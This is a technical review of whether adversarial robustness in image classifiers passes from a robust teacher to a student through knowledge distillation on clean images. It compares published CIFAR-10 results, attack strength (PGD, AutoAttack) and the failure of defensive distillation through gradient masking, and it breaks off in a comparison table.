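# Whether adversarial robustness transfers through distillation on clean inputs alone

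## Adversarial robustness, distillation and what would count as transfer

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when someone slightly alters its input to cause a mistake. In knowledge distillation, one neural network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use distillation to compress a large network into one small enough to run on a phone, and they tend to judge the result by its accuracy on ordinary images. That accuracy does not show whether the student has also inherited the teacher's robustness. The answer is least obvious when the student trains only on unaltered images.

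Published results differ on whether robustness transfers through distillation on clean inputs alone. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, found that a student could keep most of its teacher's robustness this way, while Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, reported that standard distillation fails to preserve it. Comparing such claims requires knowing which attack the researchers ran, how much it could change the input, and what they measured the student against.

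### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it, and that the same change can fool a second network trained on different images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) stressed that such changes are deliberately chosen worst cases, and that networks misclassify the changed images with high confidence.

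The formal definition is short. Suppose a classifier $g$ gives every class a score and picks the highest, and suppose it correctly puts an image $x$ in class $c$. An adversarial example is any valid image $z$ for which

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \le \epsilon .$$

The radius $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by the distance $d$. Most work on robust distillation uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

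Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, and it depends heavily on the radius. At radius zero it equals clean accuracy, the score without any attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half the full range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can withstand such an attack.

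The attack matters just as much. Nobody can check every image within the radius, so researchers search for a bad one. The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the original image or at a random point near it, computes how the network's loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel one small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back inside the radius if it has strayed out:

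$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects the image back into the allowed radius. PGD-20 repeats this step twenty times. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean images. At radius 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

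PGD can also fail outright because it follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the correct class approaches 1. Multiplying all of a network's logits (its raw class scores) by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it can make the gradient round to exactly zero, so that PGD has no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because the attack can't find a useful gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated it on a published CIFAR-10 network, where dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed distillation from an ordinary teacher as a defence, but later attacks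 broke it, and Goldblum and colleagues attributed its apparent success to gradient masking.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks with fixed settings, to catch such cases. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published classifiers, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them. One network scored 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% under the full ensemble. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, which a determined attacker may still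 outperform. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, ranks its entries by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack lowers a well-made defence's reported robust accuracy by only a few points, but weak attacks can overstate its robustness too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports robust accuracy for one network at one radius, 0.031 (practically 8/255), ranging from 56.43% under PGD with 1,000 steps to 81.58% under an older attack. AutoAttack later reduced the same network's robust accuracy to 53.08%. A claim of "80% robust" that doesn't name the attack could therefore describe this network or a far better one.

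### How the teacher becomes robust

Most robust teachers come from adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed image. Because the weights $\theta$ change after every batch, the attack has to be rerun each time. TRADES, a variant from Zhang and colleagues, keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for the largest gap an attack can produce between the network's outputs on the clean image and on a perturbed copy.

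This kind of robustness usually lowers accuracy on clean images. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the TRADES penalty from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. A robust teacher's outputs therefore differ from a normal teacher's even on clean images, and a student that copies only those outputs can learn about the teacher's robustness only from these differences.

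### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its standard form, in which the student learns from the teacher's whole probability vector, the soft label, as well as or instead of the single correct class. They reasoned that even the teacher's small probabilities carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW may have only a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still far higher than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot.

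In a confident teacher those probabilities can be too small to affect training, so the method divides all logits by a temperature $t$ before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}} .$$

If a teacher gives a photograph of a cat the logits 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck, the soft label at temperature 1 is 87.9% cat, 11.9% dog and 0.2% truck. At temperature 4, it is 54.7% cat, 33.1% dog and 12.2% truck. The order is the same, but the teacher's higher score for dog than for truck, which reflects the cat's closer resemblance to a dog, now has some weight in the loss.

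With $S^t$ and $T^t$ for the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature $t$, and $y$ for the true label, Goldblum and colleagues write the loss on one image as

$$\alpha\, t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\left(S^t(x), T^t(x)\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\left(S^t(x), y\right).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. The term $\ell$ is cross-entropy on the true label. The label weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. At $\alpha = 1$, the student is trained only to match the teacher, and the true labels are not used. Without the factor $t^2$, changing the temperature would also change this balance, because a high temperature shrinks the gradient of the matching term roughly as $1/t^2$. Hinton and colleagues compute the true-label term at temperature 1, while Goldblum and colleagues compute it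 at $t$. This small difference disappears at $\alpha = 1$, where the true-label term is zero.

Hinton and colleagues also give a reason to think that transfer on clean inputs could work. They trained a large network on handwritten digits shifted by up to two pixels, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, trained without shifts or any other regularisation, made 146. Training the smaller network to match the large one's soft labels as well, still on unshifted digits only, reduced its errors to 74. The student seems to have gained some of the benefit of the shifted digits without seeing them, although the teacher had other advantages in training that could explain part of the improvement. A two-pixel shift is also a mild test compared with an adversarial perturbation, which is the worst change within the allowed radius. A student can agree with its teacher on nearly every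 ordinary image and still fail on adversarial ones.

### What "clean inputs alone" means

Training on clean inputs alone means that the student's loss uses no images perturbed to fool the student or the teacher. The loss compares the two networks only on training images and ordinary variations of them. Random crops and horizontal flips, both of which Goldblum and colleagues used, are allowed because they are not chosen to fool a network. This excludes adversarially robust distillation (ARD), which trains the student to match the teacher's output on a clean image when the student is given an adversarially perturbed version of it.

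Only the student's training is restricted to clean inputs; the teacher can still be trained on adversarial examples. It usually has been, with a new perturbation of every image on each pass through the data. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) summarises earlier research by saying that adversarial training is the real source of robustness and distillation is an efficient way to transfer it. Clean distillation tests how much of that robustness can transfer when the student trains without adversarial examples.

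A student distilled on clean inputs alone can copy the teacher's internal features and input gradients as well as its soft labels. The input gradient is the derivative of the teacher's loss or output with respect to the pixels. Copying it at a clean image still counts as clean-input distillation, as long as the gradient isn't used to create adversarial examples for the student to train on.

### Three yardsticks and a ratio

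A student's robust accuracy should be compared with that of three other networks. A normally trained network of the same architecture gives the floor, and the teacher shows how much robustness there was to pass on. An adversarially trained network of the student's architecture shows what the student might have reached with that training, which takes more compute. Goldblum and colleagues measured most of these on CIFAR-10, with ResNet18 as the teacher and MobileNetV2, which has about a fifth as many parameters, as the student. They don't report a MobileNetV2 trained normally on labels alone; the closest is one distilled from a normally trained teacher.

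| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Normal | 94.75% | 0.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | Distilled from the normal ResNet18 | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18, the robust teacher | Adversarial | 76.54% | 44.46% |
| MobileNetV2 | Adversarial | 80.50% | 46.90% |

A normally trained network has zero accuracy under attack at this radius, so if a clean-distilled student scores well above zero, the robust teacher must be responsible, provided the attack has not failed. At a much smaller radius, a normal network would still classify some attacked inputs correctly, and that accuracy would have to be subtracted from the student's score first.

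The retained share is the student's robust accuracy divided by the teacher's, under the same attack at the same radius. The ratio is higher when the teacher is weak, so it means little without both accuracies. The MobileNetV2 that Goldblum and colleagues distilled from the robust ResNet18 on clean images scored 38.21%, a retained share of 86%. That teacher was weaker than the adversarially trained MobileNetV2, and the student's score is 81% of that network's. If the teacher had been the TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues measured at 56.61% under PGD-20, the same 38.21% would have been a share of about two thirds.

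### Why the answer matters

Adversarial training is slow because each step of the attack needs another forward and backward pass through the network. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at more than tenfold. On a single graphics card, Goldblum and colleagues needed 41.09 hours to train MobileNetV2 adversarially and 5.13 hours to distil it on clean images. If robustness transferred reliably, a laboratory could train one robust teacher and then distil many robust students from it, each in much less time than adversarial training would take. Small networks might benefit most, since Mądry and colleagues found that low-capacity networks trained against a strong attack could end up giving every image the same label. Faster forms of adversarial training reduce this time advantage, but they produce less robust networks. The best MobileNetV2 that Goldblum and colleagues trained with one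 of them reached 27.96% robustness, against 46.90% for the full method.

Most current research on robust distillation still trains students on adversarial examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), for example, use perturbed images in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*. Even with this training, a more robust teacher does not reliably produce a more robust student, a problem that *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) sets out to explain.

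The question also bears on an argument by Hinton and colleagues that a network's knowledge is best thought of as its mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the weights that implement it. Robustness is a hard case for that view because it concerns outputs near the training images, while clean distillation compares outputs only at the images themselves. If soft labels on clean images are enough to make a student robust, they must carry information about how the teacher behaves between those images. If the student also needs the teacher's gradients, features or starting weights, then soft labels leave out something that robustness depends on, and the improvement from adding each one roughly indicates how much.

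## Copying a robust teacher's soft labels on clean images

The soft label is the simplest thing a student can copy. It takes one forward pass through the teacher per image, and standard distillation uses nothing else from the teacher. Soft labels can presumably carry robustness only if the teacher has some. The researchers who first used distillation as a defence, however, started from an ordinary teacher and expected the copying itself to make the student robust.

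### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced this defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They first train a network on the true labels with its logits divided by a high temperature, then record its soft labels for the training images at the same temperature. They train a second network on those soft labels, still at the high temperature, and set the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use. The student has the same architecture as the teacher because the aim is to resist attacks, not to compress the model. Neither network is trained on adversarial images, so this is clean distillation from a normal teacher.

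"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" tested defensive distillation with an attack that ranks pixels by how strongly each one pushes the output towards a chosen wrong class. The attack sets the highest-ranked pixels to an extreme value until the network gives that class or 112 pixels have changed. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against a normal network and 0.45% against one distilled at temperature 100. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. Most of the benefit came from the temperature. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 91% of the time against a network distilled at temperature 1, but only 24.67% at temperature 5 and 1.34% at temperature 20.

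Their explanation starts from the derivative of each output probability $p_i$ with respect to each pixel $x_j$. For logits $z$ and temperature $t$, it is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{l \neq i} p_i\, p_l\, \frac{\partial (z_i - z_l)}{\partial x_j}.$$

If the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature shrinks all of these derivatives, so a small change to a pixel changes the output less. Papernot and colleagues argued that training at a high temperature makes the weights themselves less sensitive, so the effect remains when the temperature is set back to 1. Their measurements seemed to support this. The average size of the gradient was below $10^{-40}$ on 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and on 7,908 of them after distillation at temperature 100. A few months later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive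 Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount in a single step.

### How a high temperature hides the gradient

A gradient of $10^{-40}$ is suspiciously small, since the smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision is about $10^{-38}$. A network can produce gradients of that size just by being extremely confident, even if it isn't smooth.

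The flaw is the assumption that the logits stay fixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the cross-entropy loss pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 at any temperature. If the softmax divides the logits by 100, the network can reach the same probability by making its logits 100 times larger, and it does roughly that. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in their undistilled MNIST network and 482 in the one distilled at temperature 100.

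Larger logits also have larger derivatives, which cancels the factor $1/t$ in the formula above, so the predicted smoothing doesn't happen during training. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits are still huge, and the softmax turns them into probabilities that are almost exactly 1 and 0. Every term in the sum contains the product of two different classes' probabilities, and these products are all close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability.

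In a two-class network, a gap of 5 between the logits gives the wrong class a probability of 0.67%. If the network trains at temperature 100, it needs a gap of 500 for the same probability. At temperature 1, a gap of 500 gives the wrong class a probability of about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability, so it rounds to zero as well. Scaling up the logits doesn't move the decision boundary, where the gap is zero, so the adversarial examples remain at the same distance.

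The original results already contained a sign of this. Papernot and colleagues averaged the network's confidence over the CIFAR-10 test set, counting a wrong answer as zero. The average was 71.85% at temperature 1 and 81.06% at temperature 20, where the network's accuracy was 81.39%. At temperature 20, the network's average confidence on the images it got right was therefore about 99.6% (81.06/81.39). Papernot and colleagues took the extra confidence as a benefit of the method.

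They also trained the MNIST network on targets of 0.9 for the correct class and a small equal value for every other class, instead of the teacher's soft labels. The attack succeeded 86% of the time against this network, compared with about 1% against the distilled one. They concluded that the defence depends on what soft labels convey about the relations between classes. Masking may explain the difference just as well, because training on a target of 0.9 doesn't push the network's confidence towards 1.

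### The attacks that broke it

Carlini and Wagner made two small changes to the attack. They divided the logits by the training temperature before the softmax, which restores the gradient, and changed how the attack scores each pixel. Against an MNIST network distilled at temperature 100, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, less than 5% of the image. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They note that the comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but they found no sign that distillation had made the network safer.

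Carlini and Wagner's second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three attacks, one for each common measure of the size of a change: the number of altered pixels, the Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any pixel. All three succeeded against networks distilled at temperature 100, on 100% of the images tried from both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The distances are more informative than the success rates because these attacks search for the smallest change that works, with no fixed radius. For a randomly chosen wrong class on CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.013 on the normal network and 0.023 on the distilled one, on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, the average rose only from 0.16 to 0.18. The distilled CIFAR-10 network's average of 0.023 is about 6/255, which is still within the usual radius of 8/255.

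Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. If higher temperatures had made the networks more robust, that distance would have grown. The older pixel-changing attack did succeed less often as temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. Their measurements were therefore reproducible, but they reflected the attack's failure rather than robustness.

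Carlini and Wagner also ran a test that doesn't use the student's gradient. Adversarial examples transfer from one network to another more reliably when the first network is confident in its wrong answer, so they attacked an undefended network and required the wrong class to lead all others by a margin $\kappa$ in the logits. Nearly all such images transferred between two normal networks once $\kappa$ reached about 20. A defensively distilled network was somewhat harder to fool this way but still not robust, since all the images transferred to it at $\kappa = 40$.

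Dividing the logits by the temperature repaired several older attacks but not the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why. This doesn't change the conclusion, because their own attack using the same distance measure always succeeded. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists defensive distillation as an example of gradient masking.

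### Students of a robust ResNet18

Defensive distillation failed, but its teacher had no robustness to pass on. Goldblum and colleagues asked whether a robust teacher would do better. They reasoned that a classifier's softmax output estimates the probability of each class for images like those it trained on, and that adversarial images follow a different distribution. A normal teacher probably estimates these probabilities badly for adversarial images because it never trained on them. An adversarially trained teacher might estimate them well, and its soft labels might pass some of that information to a student.

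They trained the students on the teacher's soft labels alone ($\alpha = 1$) for 200 passes through the data. The temperature was 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-20, using Mądry and colleagues' setup, at a radius of 8/255.

They first ran the control that defensive distillation calls for, in which a normally trained ResNet18 taught a second ResNet18 and a MobileNetV2 at temperature 30. Both students scored above 93% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. They then replaced the teacher with an adversarially trained ResNet18 and changed nothing else. The ResNet18 student reached 40.13% robust accuracy and the MobileNetV2 student 38.21%, compared with 44.46% for the teacher. The table gives all of their main results for clean distillation at $\alpha = 1$, with retained shares calculated from their figures.

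| Data | Teacher | Teacher, clean / PGD-20 | Student | Student, clean / PGD-20 | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, normal | 94.75% / 0.0% | ResNet18 | 94.92% / 0.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, normal | 94.75% / 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% / 0.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, adversarial | 76.54% / 44.46% | ResNet18 | 76.13% / 40.13% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, adversarial | 76.54% / 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% / 38.21% | 85.9% |
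| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, adversarial | 84.41% / 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% / 5.46% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92% / 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% / 21.69% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, adversarial | 59.9% / 28.36% | MobileNetV2 | 25.54% / 1.30% | 4.6% |

With the ResNet18 teacher, the size of the student made little difference. The much smaller MobileNetV2 scored only two points lower than the ResNet18 student. Along with the teacher's robustness, both students acquired its weakness on clean images. Their clean accuracy was within half a point of the teacher's and about 17 to 19 points below that of the normal teacher's students.

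However, the retained share is a ratio of two accuracies, so it doesn't show whether teacher and student withstand attack on the same images. Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) examined this directly in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*. They call an image an adversarial disagreement example if teacher and student agree on it but some perturbation within the radius makes them disagree. In their illustration, a student distilled on clean MNIST images and its robust teacher both classify a digit as a 3 with similar, high confidence. The teacher still classifies one perturbed copy within a radius of 0.1 as a 3, but the student classifies it as an 8. Both classify a second perturbed copy as a 3, but with very different confidence.

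### Robust teachers that passed on little

The lower rows of the table show that much less robustness transferred from a larger teacher. Goldblum and colleagues used WideResNet-34-10, which has about 46.2 million parameters, four times as many as ResNet18 and twenty times as many as the MobileNetV2 student. After adversarial training, this teacher was slightly more robust than the ResNet18 teacher, at 45.75%, but its student scored 5.46%, one seventh of what the same MobileNetV2 scored with the ResNet18 teacher.

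That student also classified 92.49% of clean test images correctly, eight points more than its teacher. The two networks must therefore disagree on at least 8% of the test set, even though the student was trained only to match the teacher, without true labels. Presumably the teacher's soft labels on the training images were close to the true labels, and the student learned from them roughly what a normal network would have learned. The ResNet18 teacher's students, by comparison, gained almost nothing in clean accuracy over their teacher and lost little of its robustness.

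The TRADES teacher's student came within a point of its teacher's clean accuracy but kept only 38.3% of its robustness, so similar clean accuracy does not guarantee transfer. The two WideResNets are still a useful comparison because they differ only in training. One teacher's robust accuracy was 1.24 times the other's, while its student's was about four times the other student's. How a teacher is made robust evidently affects how much of that robustness a student can learn from clean images.

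Adversarial training brought MobileNetV2 to 46.90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the MobileNetV2 student distilled from the TRADES WideResNet reached less than half of that. The student's small size therefore doesn't explain its low robustness by itself, although the large size gap may make a WideResNet harder to imitate.

The teacher's robust accuracy did not predict the student's either. Of the three robust CIFAR-10 teachers, the least robust, a ResNet18, produced the most robust MobileNetV2 student, with 38.21% robust accuracy. The most robust teacher, a TRADES WideResNet, produced a student with 21.69%.

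On CIFAR-100, the student failed to copy its teacher even on clean images, classifying only 25.54% of them correctly against the teacher's 59.9%. Its retained share of 4.6%, the lowest in the table, is therefore not clear evidence that robustness failed to transfer. A network can't be more accurate under attack than it is without one, so the student's robust accuracy could not have exceeded 25.54%. Goldblum and colleagues trained another MobileNetV2 adversarially on CIFAR-100 and reached 55.62% clean and 22.80% robust accuracy, so the architecture can do far better on this data.

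Even so, poor copying explains only part of the lost robustness. The teacher's robust accuracy was nearly half its clean accuracy, while the student's was about one-twentieth. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the true labels a weight of 5%, the student's clean accuracy recovered to 75.94%, but its robust accuracy fell to 0.02%.

One of the four robust teachers passed on most of its robustness through clean images. This shows that transfer can happen, as Goldblum and colleagues claim, but it is weak evidence that another teacher's robustness would transfer. They also report only one figure for each pair of networks, so the two-point difference between the ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 students could be due to chance. The gap between 38.21% and 5.46% is far too wide for chance to explain.

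### Is the 38 to 40% real?

The history of defensive distillation makes this a fair question about any distilled student that looks robust. All the figures in the table come from PGD-20, which could fail for the same reason the earlier attacks did.

The high distillation temperature is unlikely to have made the students look robust by hiding the gradient. Students of the normally trained ResNet18 were also trained at temperature 30, and they would have looked robust too, but PGD-20 fooled them on every image. Goldblum and colleagues also distilled the robust ResNet18 onto MobileNetV2 at temperature 1, which doesn't inflate the logits, and the student still reached 35.44% robust accuracy.

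The form of the loss also suggests that the student's logits are not inflated. In defensive distillation, the teacher itself trains at the high temperature, so its logits are already very large when the student begins to copy them. Goldblum and colleagues used robust teachers from the standard recipes for adversarial training and TRADES, which don't raise the temperature. During distillation, they divided the teacher's and student's logits by the same number. If the two networks match after that division, they also match before it, up to a constant added to every logit, which doesn't affect the softmax. A student that copies its teacher well therefore ends up with logits of ordinary size. A true-label term computed at temperature 30 could still push the logits up, but the loss has no such term at $\alpha = 1$.

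A network can make gradient attacks unreliable in other ways, such as by curving so sharply around each image that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient nearby. Researchers usually check for this with stronger attacks. Goldblum and colleagues ran several at 8/255: PGD with 1,000 steps, PGD-20 with 100 random restarts, a variant with momentum, and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. They tested four MobileNetV2 networks, none of them a clean-distilled student. Two were trained with full and fast versions of adversarial training and two with ARD and its fast version, so all four had trained on perturbed images. The 1,000-step attack lowered their scores by about one point at most compared with PGD-20, for example from 46.90% to 46.51% for the adversarially trained network.

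That is mildly reassuring about PGD-20 as a measure of robustness, but less so for the clean-distilled students. Training against PGD tends to produce networks on which PGD works properly, and those students were not trained that way. Most of the added attacks also use the same kind of gradient as PGD-20, so they would fail in the same cases. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, did not exist yet.

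Research on robust distillation now routinely uses AutoAttack, but usually on students trained on perturbed images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports clean, PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for students trained with ARD and four later methods in the same family. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* takes a wide range of teachers from RobustBench and averages the AutoAttack accuracy of each teacher's ResNet-18 students over six such methods. It labels a teacher ineffective if this average is more than three points below the 46.46% of a TRADES baseline, and some robust teachers meet that criterion. The differences Goldblum and colleagues found between teachers therefore also appear under AutoAttack and with perturbed training images. Because these students weren't trained on clean images alone, their results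 can't confirm the 38.21%.

The TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues trained scored about three and a half points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. If the MobileNetV2 student lost as much, it would keep roughly 35%. It could well lose more, since Croce and Hein found that AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of some published defences by over ten points. But when the same architecture learned from a normal teacher, it made no correct predictions under PGD-20. For the student's robustness to be wholly false, PGD-20 would have to fail on 38% of the test images for some reason that had no effect with the normal teacher. Most likely, the robustness is real and the 38% figure is a few points too high.

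Shao and colleagues later tested plain distillation and got much lower numbers. They distilled a TRADES WideResNet into MobileNetV2, nearly the same pairing as in the fourth robust result above, and in the case they highlight the student reached 5.97% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, a student trained with plain distillation reached 1.5%. They also ran AutoAttack, and found that on ImageNet it followed the same trend as PGD for students trained with their own method, which also matches input gradients.

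These results don't contradict the 38.21%. Shao and colleagues used a kind of teacher that had already transferred poorly for Goldblum and colleagues, and they gave the true labels the same weight in the loss as the teacher's soft labels. Goldblum and colleagues had found that robustness disappears quickly once the true labels have any substantial weight.

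## How label weight, temperature and the choice of clean images change the result

Goldblum and colleagues measured 38.21% robust accuracy for a MobileNetV2 student trained without true labels, at a temperature of 30, on randomly cropped and flipped images. When they varied each of these settings, adding true labels had by far the largest effect, which explains much of why Shao and colleagues concluded that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness.

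### The weight on the true labels

Hinton and colleagues suggested mixing the teacher's soft labels with the true labels to make students more accurate. Goldblum and colleagues tested how this mixture affects robustness by distilling the adversarially trained ResNet18 into MobileNetV2 at six values of $\alpha$, the weight on matching the teacher. They used CIFAR-10 and measured robustness against PGD-20 at 8/255.

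| Weight on the teacher ($\alpha$) | Weight on the true labels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 82.93% | 28.36% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 91.58% | 9.65% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 92.34% | 7.96% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 92.33% | 7.54% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 92.14% | 2.73% |

When the true labels had 1% of the weight, the student lost a quarter of its robustness and gained six points of clean accuracy. At 5%, it lost three quarters of its robustness, and its clean accuracy was within two points of what the same architecture reached with a normal teacher. The lower rows change much less, and the small differences between them may be chance, since there is only one figure per setting.

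The two kinds of label differ most on images that the robust teacher classifies with low confidence. Ordinary photographs contain many non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training discourages the teacher from relying on these features, so it has low confidence on images that can't be classified without them.

Suppose the teacher assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 55% for cat, 33% for dog and 12% for truck. A student with the same output has a matching loss of zero, and any extra confidence in "cat" increases that loss. Its cross-entropy on the true label is still 0.60, and approaches zero only as the probability of "cat" approaches 1. The student can reduce this cross-entropy with any pattern that separates cats from dogs in the training images, including patterns that an attacker can easily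 reverse. The student never trains on perturbed images, so the true-label term does not favour robust patterns over the others.

The clean accuracies fit this explanation. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the student's accuracy on clean test images was 15 percentage points higher than its teacher's, so it must have used information that the teacher did not use.

True labels also reduced robust accuracy much less in ARD, where the student trains on perturbed images, so patterns that fail under attack raise the loss. With a TRADES WideResNet as the teacher, a 5% weight on the true labels lowered the ARD student's robust accuracy from 50.42% to 46.28%, and a 50% weight lowered it to 13.09%.

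The drop at 1% is still larger than the published formula for the loss would suggest. If both terms use the same temperature $t$, the loss is lowest when the student's output equals a blend of the teacher's label and the true label, in which the true label's share is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha t^2 + 1 - \alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.99$ and $t = 30$, the true-label term has only about 0.001% of the total weight, because the factor $t^2$ multiplies the teacher's term by 900. Even with probabilities flattened at temperature 30, that would shift the correct class's logit by only about 0.003, which could hardly lower robust accuracy by ten points. Perhaps the software computed the true-label term at temperature 1, as Hinton and colleagues do, which would make it much stronger. The sweep leaves little doubt about the direction of the effect, but two papers that use the same $\alpha$ may balance the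 two terms differently.

### Temperature

Temperature made little difference. With no true labels, the MobileNetV2 student reached 35.44% robust accuracy at temperature 1 and between 38.21% and 38.65% at temperatures 10, 30, 50 and 100. Its clean accuracy stayed between 76% and 78%.

The flat stretch from 10 to 100 follows from the loss. When $t$ is large, $e^{z/t}$ is close to $1 + z/t$. If each network's logits average zero over the $N$ classes, the gradient of the matching term with respect to the student's logit for class $i$ is

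$$t\,(S_i^t - T_i^t) \approx \frac{z_i^S - z_i^T}{N},$$

where $z_i^S$ and $z_i^T$ are the student's and teacher's logits. The temperature cancels out. Above some point, a higher temperature therefore no longer changes what the student learns, which is to copy the teacher's logits with equal weight on every class.

At temperature 1, the gradient for each class is the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities, which is tiny when both are low. The student therefore learns little about how the teacher ranks unlikely classes. This may explain why it loses three points of robustness, although a gap of that size between two runs is not strong evidence.

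### Why Shao and colleagues found so little transfer

Shao and colleagues used plain distillation as the baseline for their gradient-matching method. Their CIFAR-10 experiment closely resembles one that Goldblum and colleagues ran, and the teachers' scores are so similar that both groups may have used the same published network.

| | Goldblum and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (clean / PGD-20) | TRADES WideResNet (84.92% / 56.61%) | TRADES WideResNet (84.92% / 56.68%) |
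| Student | MobileNetV2 | MobileNetV2 |
| Passes through the data | 200 | 200 |
| Weight on teacher / true labels | 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Temperature | 30 | Not stated |
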